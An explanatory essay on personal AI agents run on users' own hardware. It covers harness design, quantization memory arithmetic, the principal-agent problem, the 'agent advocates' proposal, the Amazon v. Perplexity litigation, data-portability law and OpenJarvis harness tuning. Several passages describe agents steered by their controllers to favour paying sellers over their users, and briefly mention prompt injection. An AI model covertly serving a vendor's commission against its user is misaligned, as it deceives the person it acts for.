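# Personal AI agents that run on the user's own hardware

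## What a local personal agent is made of and whom it can serve

A personal AI agent is software built on a language model that reads one person's data and takes actions on that person's behalf. If someone types "find me a flight to Maria's wedding", the agent can look up the invitation in their inbox, check the date against their calendar, search for fares and, if they allow it, buy the ticket. Whoever controls the software that reads this private information can use what it finds and influence which flight the agent returns. Some developers and users therefore want agents that run on the user's own hardware, hoping that these agents will work for the user and not for a vendor. How far that hope holds depends on the part of the agent, because different people can control different parts.

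The best-known personal agents of late 2026 run in the cloud, on their vendors' computers. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, describing it as "secure, private" (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Three weeks after Muse's launch, OpenAI released Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases. On 2 December it brought Dots to Europe and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month; the cheapest individual plan with access had previously cost $100 (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). People can also install agents on their own computers. One is Hermes Agent, free software from the AI lab Nous Research, which runs on Windows, macOS and Linux and can use a model on the same machine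 or in the cloud.

### The flight request, part by part

The request first reaches the harness, the program around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and permissions and carries out the model's actions. A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open an inbox. The harness assembles an input, sends it to the model and reads the output. If the output contains a request for a tool, such as a search of the inbox for "wedding", the harness runs the search, adds the results to the input and sends it back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops to ask the user for approval.

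Meta and OpenAI control the harnesses of Muse and Dots. Users can change some settings, but the companies decide which settings exist and what their defaults are. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026) describes a permission system in Muse that separates reading an account from writing to it, and Dots have custom rules and approval requirements. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* found that Muse's default permission setting prompts the user for only some actions. Hermes Agent is open source under the permissive MIT licence, so its users can read and change the code that decides when to ask for approval. Few users will do this, but those who do can tell others what they find.

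The next part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Whoever operates the agent writes it. If a company wanted its agent to favour a partner airline, the easiest way would be to add one line here, which the user might never see. Hermes Agent takes its identity from SOUL.md, a text file on the user's disk that replaces the built-in text in the first slot of the system prompt. The installer writes a starter version and, according to Nous Research, never overwrites a file the user already has. Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* lists further layers that the harness adds after the identity, including guidance on tools and on the particular model. Unlike with the cloud products, the user can inspect and edit the whole prompt.

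The harness also has a retrieval memory of stored notes and documents, which it looks up and adds to the model's input without changing the model. For the flight, a useful note might be "no departures before 8 a.m., aisle seat". Hermes Agent keeps its core memory in two small files on disk. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* gives their limits as 2,200 characters for the agent's own notes and 1,375 for a profile of the user. Users who find a false statement about themselves there can delete it with a text editor. Muse keeps the agent and its data on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Meta states that it does not share conversations and data on that machine with its advertising systems, and that users can opt out of having their interactions used to improve its models. Engadget found that this use was on by default. Muse users have no file to inspect, so they have to trust Meta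 to keep both promises.

All of this text then goes to the model, which produces the next step, such as which dates to search or how to weigh a lower price against a layover. Meta runs Muse on its own model, Muse Spark. OpenAI started Dots on its GPT-6 Astra model and in November began to route some of their tasks to models that need less computing power. A user with a local model, which runs on hardware the user controls, picks the model and keeps it until they choose to replace it. They did not train it, and at most they can add an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on their own data.

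Finally, the agent needs tool servers, programs that supply outside data or carry out actions, to reach services such as the mail provider, the fare search and the payment service. It usually connects to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. Running the agent at home does not change who owns those services. A fare-search company still decides which fares to return and in what order. A company can also refuse to deal with agents at all, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse from shopping on its site. A Hermes Agent user can choose which MCP servers to connect and filter the tools they offer, according to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, but cannot force a shop to accept orders from an agent.

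*Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent differently, separating the model from the engine that runs it, grouping tools with memory, and adding a part for learning from past use. It does so because developers of existing agents tuned the prompts, tool descriptions and memory settings for a particular cloud model. Accuracy falls when a user swaps in a local model without changing the rest, so being able to control each part separately does not yet give a user parts that work well together.

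### Open weights and the memory they need

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models on its own servers and sells access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, such as Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, modify and redistribute it, including commercially (eWeek, *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*). Once the file is on a user's disk, Alibaba cannot change or replace that copy. The download consists of weights and configuration files, without the training data, so the user can run and alter the model but cannot see what it was trained on.

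Whether it runs at a usable speed is mostly a matter of memory. A model of this kind uses all of its weights for every token (the word fragment in which models read and write), so they should all fit in fast memory. The space they take is simple to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, more than almost any home computer can provide. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, the same model needs 13.5 GB.

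Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the method rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, and its accuracy depends on how those values are chosen. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) describes how llama.cpp, a common program for running models locally, divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own evenly spaced set of values. If the weights in one block lie between −0.8 and 0.7, the sixteen values are 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and no weight changes by more than 0.05. If the whole model shared one set of values and a single outlying weight stretched the range to between −8 and 7, the values would be 1.0 apart and 0.234 would become zero.

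Each block must also store its own scale. If 32 weights share one 16-bit scale, each weight in effect takes 4.5 bits, and the model grows to about 15.2 GB. Practical versions also keep some sensitive layers at higher precision. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide from a company that publishes quantized models, therefore lists a requirement of 17 to 19 GB at 4 bits. It lists 31 GB at 8 bits and 56 GB at 16 bits.

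The context, meaning everything the model has in front of it during a task, takes further memory. For each token of input the model stores intermediate results so that it need not compute them again. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives the figures from which one can calculate this. Of the model's 64 layers only 16 use full attention, the kind whose storage grows with every token. Each of those layers keeps four key vectors and four value vectors of 256 numbers:

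2 × 16 layers × 4 × 256 = 32,768 numbers per token

At two bytes each, that makes 64 KB per token. An input of 32,768 tokens, very roughly 25,000 English words, takes 2.1 GB. The full context of 262,144 tokens would take 17 GB, about as much as the quantized weights themselves. This memory use makes it hard for a local agent to read ten years of mail at once, so for the wedding flight the harness has to search the inbox and pass a few messages to the model.

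A graphics card with 24 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, can hold the 4-bit model and a moderate context. A Mac with 24 GB can too, but with less room to spare, because the operating system and open programs share that memory. Tom's Guide's *Ditch the data center* describes running Hermes Agent with a 3-bit version on a laptop with 32 GB. It advises people with 8 to 16 GB to stay with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which handle complex tasks poorly. The laptop took three or four minutes to cross-check a 50-page PDF against a calendar, compared with 30 to 60 seconds in the cloud. A model with open weights may still be too large for these machines. Alibaba also released the weights of a related 2.4-trillion-parameter model, which takes up 397 GB even when Unsloth compresses it to little more than one bit per parameter.

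Quantization barely lowers an agent's final scores, but those scores can hide changes in its intermediate steps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared coding agents at 16 and 4 bits and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, yet one model, Devstral, tried its tool in 42% of cases before quantization and in 27% or 21% after it, depending on the method. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), where agents served a simulated customer, scores also held steady, while the share of tool calls that named a tool outside the agent's list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The 16-bit model had also invented nearly all of these tools, so quantization seems to have amplified an existing fault and created hardly any new ones. A call to a missing tool usually fails, and the agent tries again. These retries take significant time on a slow laptop, and a benchmark score would not have warned the user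 about them.

### Four questions that "local" runs together

The words "local", "private" and "self-hosted" each bear on some of four separate questions about an agent: where the model runs, who trained it, who writes its instructions, and where the data goes. The words don't settle who the agent works for, though people use them as if they did. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the others, as a comparison of three ways to handle the flight request shows.

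| | Cloud product (Muse, Dots) | Hermes Agent with a cloud model | Hermes Agent with Qwen3.8-27B on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the model run? | On the vendor's servers | On a model company's servers | On the user's machine |
| Who trained it? | The vendor | The model company | Alibaba |
| Who writes its instructions? | The vendor, with some settings for the user | The user and Nous Research; the model's host could add more | The user and Nous Research |
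| Where does the data go? | To the vendor and the connected services | To the model company and the connected services | To the connected services only |

The middle column is easy to mistake for the right-hand one. Ollama, a program for running models at home, offers to install Hermes Agent and then lets the user choose a model, "local or cloud". Either way, the harness is the same, and SOUL.md and the memory files stay on the user's disk. But with a cloud model, every passage of mail that the harness selects for the flight search leaves the user's machine, so the user still gives away data despite controlling the agent's instructions. This seems to be the normal case. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, a widely used self-hosted agent, send nearly every query to models in the cloud.

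A "self-hosted" agent can run outside the user's home. Nous Research advertises that its agent can run on a rented server for $5 a month, and that users can talk to it through Telegram or WhatsApp, which means their messages also pass through another company.

Apple Intelligence and Google's Gemini Nano include models that run on the user's device, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues class both as closed systems that depend on the vendor's software to run and that users can't train further. With such a system, the user's data can stay on the device, but the vendor still decides how the assistant behaves.

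The row showing who trained the model hardly changes across the table, because in every column it was a company. If training left the model with a bias towards certain brands, say, or a habit of giving in early when it bargains, the downloaded copy will have it too. A user cannot find such a trait by reading the model's 27 billion parameters, but they can test for it. Local users have an advantage here because the model they test today is the same one they will run tomorrow.

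### The principal-agent problem

Economists studied the principal-agent problem long before software could act for people. It is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows things you do not, to act in your interest. The problem has three ingredients. The agent has information that the principal lacks (hidden information), the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does (hidden action), and the two want different things (diverging aims).

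Suppose the search for the wedding flight finds two suitable tickets, one for $410 and one for $450. The seller of the $450 ticket pays the company that runs the agent an 8% commission, or $36. If the agent picks that ticket, the user loses $40 and the company gains $36, a combined loss of $4. Both should therefore be able to gain from a deal. If the user paid the company $38 each time the agent chose the cheaper ticket, each would be $2 better off.

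The deal fails because the user never learns of the $410 fare, so they do not know there is anything to pay for. Even if they paid the fee, they could not tell whether the company had kept its side. It could take the $38, return the $450 ticket anyway and collect $74. If diverging aims were the only problem, the two parties could haggle, but hidden information and hidden action prevent that.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe almost the same case, in which an agent finds an item at $425 and at $450 and picks the more expensive offer because its company has a deal with the seller. They also warn against treating software like a human agent, since fines and prison do not discipline a program. A program collects no commission, so the aims that can diverge from the user's are those of the people who control its parts.

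What those people want depends on how they make money. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps, according to Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. That revenue need not come from sellers, because Muse also has paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, and a company that depends on subscriptions has reason to keep its subscribers satisfied. A flat subscription still creates a smaller conflict of interest. The vendor pays for the computing, so another round of fare searches costs the vendor money and saves money only for the user. When OpenAI routes a Dot's task to a cheaper model, the result may be just as good, and OpenAI says that its newest models do better on demanding tasks with less output, but users can't easily check that for their own flights.

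With a fully local agent, nobody earns a commission just for running the harness, and the user can have the agent log every search and every fare returned, which removes much of the hidden action. But if the fare-search service leaves the $410 ticket out of its results because another airline pays it more, even an agent that works only for the user will report $450 as the best price it found, and the log will show no cheaper fare.

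An agent can also fail its user without a conflict of interest. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, which they class as an errant tool rather than a disloyal one. The distinction matters when choosing between a local model and a stronger one in the cloud, because a weak agent can cost its user more than a disloyal one's commission would.

### Instructions, preferences and interests

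Even if every part of the agent answers to the user alone, it is not obvious what serving that user means. Their instructions are what they told the agent to do. Their preferences are what they would choose from the options in front of them. Their interests are what would be good for them, whether or not they want it.

A user's instruction, preference and interest usually agree, but when they don't, the agent has to go by one of them. Suppose the user types "book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday". The cheapest flight costs $410, leaves at 6 a.m. and has a six-hour layover. Old bookings in the inbox show that the user has paid up to $100 extra for a direct flight every time one was available, and there is a direct flight for $470. A letter from a clinic, also in the inbox, advises against flying for two weeks after Tuesday's ear operation. The user has read the letter and means to go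 to a wedding in Lisbon anyway. The $410 ticket follows the instruction and the $470 ticket fits the preference, but taking a train or staying at home is quite possibly in the user's interest.

Agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, has a partial answer. Under implied authority, an agent may do what it reasonably understands the task to require, even if the instructions don't mention it. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal allows up to $100 for a delivery by 10 a.m. The post would cost $75 but has been unreliable lately. An agent who pays a courier $95 instead is probably within its authority, but one who spends $150 is not. Preferences can fill gaps in instructions this way, but "cheapest" leaves little to fill in, so it is sensible for the flight agent to show both tickets and ask.

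The user's interests are harder to handle. An agent that ignored them would help a gambler empty a savings account. But if an agent may overrule its user for the user's own good, its decisions to do so are very difficult to audit, especially when somebody else controls one of its parts. For the flight, it seems right that the agent should mention the clinic's letter before booking and then do as it is told. A vendor that earned a commission on train tickets would have an incentive to make the agent give the letter more weight.

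## The proposal for agents controlled by users, and the access they need

Most people who book flights through an AI agent will probably get the agent from a large company with its own reasons to prefer one ticket over another. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect this by default and argue that developers and governments should resist it. They use "platform agent" to mean an agent that a platform company controls and that acts in the company's interests. They propose "agent advocates" instead, which users control and which act only for the user. Real agents will fall somewhere between the two, and the paper argues for moving as far towards the advocate as safety allows.

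### Why the default agent belongs to a platform

The argument begins with the intermediaries in a deal. Some, such as lawyers, represent one side. Others, such as eBay, go between buyers and sellers, take a cut and decide what each side can do. For example, eBay detects and forbids attempts to swap contact details, which would let a buyer and a seller trade without the platform.

Kapoor and colleagues think agents will take over this role because the companies that already hold it are likely to supply the first good ones. Platform companies can offer an agent to their huge numbers of users and train it on those users' habits. They have spent billions on AI models and want a return. If a small rival does well, they can buy it or undercut it. AI companies without a platform have a strong reason to become platform companies. This 2025 forecast has held up fairly well. Muse comes from an established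 platform company, and Dots come from OpenAI, which Kapoor and colleagues name as an aspiring one.

They expect four kinds of harm from platform agents. First, the agents would make surveillance more damaging. Targeted advertising today works on averages, and nearly everyone ignores any given ad, but a company whose agent has read someone's mail for years could act on that person's particular weaknesses. Platform agents would also control attention, since an agent that reads the web for its user chooses what the user hears about and in what tone. They would let companies extract more rent from transactions, because users who no longer compare offers can't tell when the agent favours sellers who pay. Finally, they would help companies police their users, because the guardrails that block dangerous actions can also block actions the company merely dislikes.

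The paper derives these harms from the companies' incentives and does not measure them. Rent seems the most likely, because the mechanism already exists. Zuckerberg expects Meta to receive a small commission on Muse's transactions, according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*. On surveillance, Meta promises to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems. But it also discloses that using Muse can influence the ads a person sees and that the agent's browsing "will appear as your activity", as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) reports. An agent that exploits one person's weaknesses is more speculative.

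In *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, Reisman and Whitt (2024) distinguish an agent's capability from its relationship to the user, meaning how far it has the authority to represent the user and does so faithfully. They observe that developers concentrate on capability. Muse could become much better at finding flights without representing its user any more faithfully.

An advocate could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Either would let users see what the agent does and control what data it collects. In the cloud option, the user rents a computer whose memory stays encrypted while it runs, so the company operating it cannot read the contents. The user then has to trust the chip's maker more than the operator. Kapoor and colleagues included this option because they thought running a good enough agent on a personal device would not be feasible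 for some time.

An advocate could also provide features that no platform would build. It could read a social network for its user and pass on the posts without the ads, or combine several messaging services in one group chat. This would make it easier for users to leave a platform, which would give the platform less power even over people who stay.

### What the three demands would change

Kapoor and colleagues want broad public access to computing power and to models that platforms do not own. A small company can already build an advocate on a closed model, but the supplier may change its terms or its strategy. Open weights protect against that, but the companies that release them, such as Meta, Google and Alibaba, can stop, and their licences may forbid agents that draw revenue away from their platforms. Chinese developers must also follow their government's content rules. The paper therefore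 asks democratic governments to support public models and affordable computing to run them on. For someone with an 8 GB laptop, this could mean a public model on a cheap private server. Someone who already runs Qwen3.8-27B at home would notice little at first, but could switch to a public model if Alibaba released no successor.

The proposal also includes open standards for interoperability and safety. Each agent would carry a credential that lists its capabilities and tools and links it, perhaps anonymously, to a person or company responsible for its actions. Shared protocols would let agents from different makers interact. Independent servers called clearinghouses, modelled on payment networks, would monitor for fraud, collusion and prompt injection (text planted in material the agent reads that the model treats as instructions). A user could tell their agent to deal only with agents that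 hold a credential. Self-hosted agents fit awkwardly into this scheme because a user who edits their own harness no longer runs the certified version, and the paper does not settle who would certify the new one.

Their third demand is for market regulation. Competition authorities could ban platforms from blocking agents on the pages that people see, and might also require them to offer authorised agents an API, a direct interface for programs. The paper compares this to net neutrality, the principle that a network operator must treat all traffic alike. Shops can only block agents they recognise, so introducing credentials before a right of entry would make blocking easier. The rule would also protect platform agents. Amazon would have to admit Muse as well as every self-hosted agent, and Meta would probably gain the most because it has millions of users.

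### Competition, money and control

If platform agents cheat, users might simply leave. Competition clearly works on the things that users can see, such as the price of access to Dots. Hidden steering is much harder to punish. Suppose an agent steers its user in one booking out of 20 and each time costs them $40, an average of $2 per booking. A tester sends the same requests to this agent and to an honest one and compares the prices paid. Fares also differ for many innocent reasons, say with a standard deviation of $60. For an 80% chance of detecting the steering at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

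(1.96 + 0.84)² × 60² ÷ 2² ≈ 7,000 pairs of bookings

If the tester could see every fare the agent had found, 60 bookings would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. So reputation could discipline platform agents if their makers opened the logs to outsiders. Without that access, a user has little chance of noticing, and one who does notice and switches has to start again with an agent that doesn't know them. Kapoor and colleagues expect this loss of accumulated knowledge to make agents harder to leave than any website.

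Funding is the harder problem for advocates. A platform can give its agent away and earn from sellers, but an advocate has to charge its user or find another source of funds. At $20 a month, an advocate costs $240 a year. If a free platform agent raised the price of every purchase by 8%, its user would have to spend $3,000 a year through it for the advocate to pay for itself. People who spend less have a financial reason to accept the platform agent's steering.

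Kapoor and colleagues concede that companies that start out on the user's side face the same temptations as platforms. Perplexity, an AI company, presents its shopping agent as the user's own assistant. In November 2026, users of its Comet browser filed a proposed class action alleging that Comet kept collecting the addresses of websites they visited after they had switched collection off (CNA, *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*). No court has ruled on the allegation yet.

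Free software answers part of this objection. Another copy of Hermes Agent costs Nous Research almost nothing, and someone who already owns a suitable computer pays mainly for electricity. If the developers stopped serving users' interests, users could keep the old version or move to one that somebody else maintains. But maintenance costs money because the agent must be updated as shops and mail services change, and public funding for models would not cover that work.

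Even a funded advocate may serve its user badly because it is incompetent, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the problem of making a model reliably loyal. User control seems valuable to users but not enough on its own. It removes one cause of bad service, a controller with other aims, and it helps with the remaining causes because a user who can read the log and change the instructions can find a fault and correct it.

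The effects on everyone else are less certain. Kapoor and colleagues call advocates a Pareto improvement on the default path, given suitable safety rules, which means that nobody would be worse off. That claim is too strong, because platforms would lose revenue, and people who rely on free services funded by advertising might be worse off too. So might victims of fraud, since a fraudster can also run an agent that obeys only its user.

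### Amazon v. Perplexity

None of this helps a user if the shop blocks the agent. Amazon has tried to block agents, and its dispute with Perplexity was the first in which a US federal appeals court considered whether it can. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's machine and has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The Assistant falls short of being a full advocate for the user because a company runs the model and receives part of the user's data.

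Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not admit the company's agents. The dispute centers on the user-agent string, a label that a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to have Comet use this label to signal that an agent was active. Such a signal would have let Amazon block the agent. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and demanded that it stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into the store (Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

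In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to temporarily keep its agent, Comet, out of Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, concludes that a user's permission may not be enough when a website forbids agents. The order never took full effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it during the appeal.

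On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the order out. Writing for the three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) reasoned that the hacking law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorization, which means gaining entry to it. Only the browser on the user's machine contacts Amazon's servers directly; Perplexity's servers never do. In the panel's view, the Assistant is a tool and not a person, so it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help. The judges added that courts must read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused, and that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity get in.

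The ruling is narrow. The judges decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not have to decide whose authorization counts. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on different facts or under other laws, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

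Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies more on contract law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. By 1 December, the date of the latest report, a judge had dismissed some of the new claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*), so Amazon can still win part of the case.

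**Security.** Amazon says outside agents put its customers' accounts at risk. The appeals judges found its evidence against Comet weak. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity said it had dealt with the risks and that the expert could not fully reproduce them. The judges assessed only Amazon's evidence about Comet, and prompt injection remains a danger for any agent that reads web pages.

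**Consent.** Perplexity argues that anyone allowed to log in to a site may have an agent do it for them, with the same permissions. It compares the Assistant to a browser that fills in the customer's address at checkout. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says must respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Neither comparison fits well, because a browser that fills in an address doesn't choose the product, and a delivery app doesn't order through the customer's own account with the restaurant.

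**Advertising.** Merchants pay Amazon to place their products higher in its search results, and an agent can ignore these placements. Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to shut out agents that lack "eyeballs" for Amazon's ads (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*). Amazon's public objections concern security, openness and the quality of the shopping experience. According to people familiar with the company's talks with Meta, its executives also worry about advertising, which brings in $68.6 billion a year (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). Both motives can be genuine, but advertising gives Amazon a reason to exclude even a perfectly secure agent.

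### Exclusion by contract

Platforms can still block agents after the ruling, as Amazon did with Muse in September. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Search Engine Journal points out that these conditions bind the shopper, not Meta. Amazon's complaints, however, are all about Meta. Amazon says that Meta gave no notice of Muse's visits, and that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store passwords. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

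Someone who runs both the agent's harness and its model on their own hardware has a better defence under the hacking law than Perplexity had, because no outside company sends the agent instructions. But they are also the customer who accepted Amazon's conditions, and Amazon could close their account. Labelling the agent honestly, as Amazon asks Perplexity to do, would not help them either, because Amazon wants the label in order to decide whom to refuse.

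Large companies can bargain for access instead, but people with self-hosted agents have nobody to negotiate for them. Meta and Amazon are discussing a deal to readmit Muse, and Herrera reports that they are negotiating over search results and advertising. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has asked outside agents for a "fair exchange of value". Muse could, for example, show Amazon's sponsored products, which would give the user access to the shop but make the agent less independent.

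They can shop elsewhere. Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify have welcomed outside agents, while eBay and Kohl's restrict them to varying degrees, according to The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?*. If agents become popular, shops that refuse them may lose sales and start allowing them. Jassy says few customers use outside agents so far, so this pressure is probably still weak.

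### Rights to one's own data

An agent that cannot access a shop could still learn from the records the shop holds, such as ten years of orders. Kapoor and colleagues suggest applying existing rules on data portability to agents, mainly so that users can switch providers. A new agent can also get the data it needs under these rules.

In the European Union, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a structured, machine-readable format and pass it on. The right applies where the company processes the data automatically and on the basis of consent or a contract. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 count observed behaviour, such as a search history, as provided data, but exclude the company's inferences, such as a credit score. The company normally has a month to respond,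 so an agent could use the data to learn that its user likes aisle seats, but not to find out that the airline has moved tomorrow's flight.

Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act fills this gap for some services of the largest companies, which the law calls gatekeepers. Gatekeepers must give users, and third parties whom users authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to the data that users provide or generate on those services. Amazon's marketplace is one of these services, so European customers have a right to let an agent track their orders in real time. The rule does not cover Gmail or Outlook.com, because the European Commission accepted in 2023 that they did not qualify. This matters less because most mail programs can fetch messages through older open standards.

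The United States has no general federal right of this kind. For financial data, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 entitles consumers to their account records in electronic form, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not issue a detailed rule until October 2024. The rule would have required banks and card issuers to provide at least 24 months of transactions, free of charge, to customers and to third parties they authorise. Banking groups sued immediately. In 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, began to reconsider the rule, including whether banks may charge for access and who may act as a consumer's representative. That October, before any bank had to comply, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while it reconsidered. The definition of a representative matters a good deal for local agents, because a bank could treat software on the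 customer's own laptop either as the customer or as an outsider that needs approval.

These rights cover records about a person, so they don't give an agent a shop's current prices or its full list of products. They also don't give it a right to act on what it reads. A European customer can have an agent watch every Amazon order but has no right to let it place the next one. EU payments law goes further. A 2015 directive requires banks to let licensed firms start payments from a customer's account if the customer agrees, but a person who runs an agent at home has no such licence.

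## OpenJarvis and how close local models come to cloud models

In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues thought it would be some time before a good enough agent could run on a personal device. In May 2026 Saad-Falcon and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, published a test of how far off that was. Their system, OpenJarvis, is an open-source harness for running agents on people's own machines. Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the project's home at the university, says the aim is for agents to run locally by default and call the cloud only when they have to. For the main results, the researchers switched off calls to cloud models, so the scores reflect the local models alone.

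OpenJarvis tested 11 local models and three cloud models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 508 tasks from eight benchmarks, and averaged five runs of each. PinchBench, the benchmark closest to what people want from a personal agent, consists of 23 chores such as handling email, managing a calendar and doing small research jobs. GAIA is harder. The paper uses 50 of its questions, which require web searches and several steps of reasoning, and only an exact answer counts.

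### Swapping in a small model

The researchers started with two harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, and replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that fits on an ordinary laptop. They then used OpenJarvis to rebuild the harness around the small model, without changing the model's weights.

| Harness | Model | PinchBench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.0% | 58.0% |
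| OpenClaw | Qwen3.5-9B | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| OpenClaw, rebuilt | Qwen3.5-9B | 88.4% | 41.5% |
| Hermes Agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.5% | 55.1% |
| Hermes Agent | Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Hermes Agent, rebuilt | Qwen3.5-9B | 87.9% | 40.8% |

The small model is the same before and after the rebuilding, so the improvement comes from the harness. With OpenClaw, rebuilding recovered 77% of the loss on PinchBench and 57% of the loss on GAIA. The percentages for Hermes Agent are almost the same.

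The harness matters this much because its developers tuned it for Opus and had no reason to spell out what Opus could work out for itself. The tool description "search calendar" may be enough for Opus, but a small model might pass the date in the wrong format, get an error and give up. Better prompts alone don't fix this. When the researchers applied automatic prompt optimizers to the small model, they gained only about 5 percentage points, because the optimizers left the tool descriptions, memory settings and runtime settings unchanged.

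GAIA scores recover less because the questions take many steps, and errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without error 82% of the time, but at 95% per step it succeeds only 36% of the time. These figures exaggerate the problem a little because they assume the agent never corrects a mistake. A better tool description removes some errors but can't supply the reasoning that links the steps. The researchers conclude that GAIA needs deeper reasoning than a 9-billion-parameter model can deliver in any harness. Scores from larger models in the same family support this. In OpenJarvis, before any tuning, the 9-billion model scored 35.0% on GAIA, the 27-billion model 50.4% and the 35-billion model 55.7%.

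The recovery percentages are imprecise. In the same untuned comparison, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 96.8% on PinchBench, higher than the 88.4% it reached in the harness rebuilt for it. PinchBench has 23 tasks, so the difference is about two tasks. The harness clearly has a large effect, but 77% is only a rough estimate of it.

### Five parts and a search

OpenJarvis keeps the whole set-up of an agent in one text file, which the researchers call a spec. It has five parts:

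- Intelligence: the model, how far to quantize it, and settings such as the maximum length of an answer.
- Engine: the program that runs the model, with its memory and speed settings.
- Agents: the prompts, the worked examples in them, and the loop of thinking and acting, including how many turns the agent may take.
- Tools & Memory: the tools, the descriptions of them that the model reads, and the way the agent stores and looks up notes.
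- Learning: the method for improving the other four.

A user who moves from a small computer to a large one can change the first two parts and keep the rest. Few people would know how to set all of this by hand, so the researchers automated it. They let a strong cloud model, the "teacher", edit the file for the local model:

1. The teacher reads traces, which are step-by-step records of what the local agent did. It sorts the failures into clusters, for example questions that need a calendar lookup where the agent never opens the calendar.
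2. It proposes an edit aimed at one cluster. A single edit can change several parts at once, such as the description of the calendar tool and the prompt that mentions it.
3. OpenJarvis applies the edit to a copy of the file and tests it on tasks that it has held back for this purpose.
4. It keeps the edit if the results pass a fixed rule and otherwise discards it. The loop then starts again, until five sessions in a row bring no improvement or the budget runs out.

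The rule compares the new file S′ with the current file S. If G is the score on the held-back tasks and the edit targets cluster c, OpenJarvis accepts the edit only if

G(S′, c) > G(S, c), and G(S′, k) ≥ G(S, k) − 1 percentage point for every other cluster k

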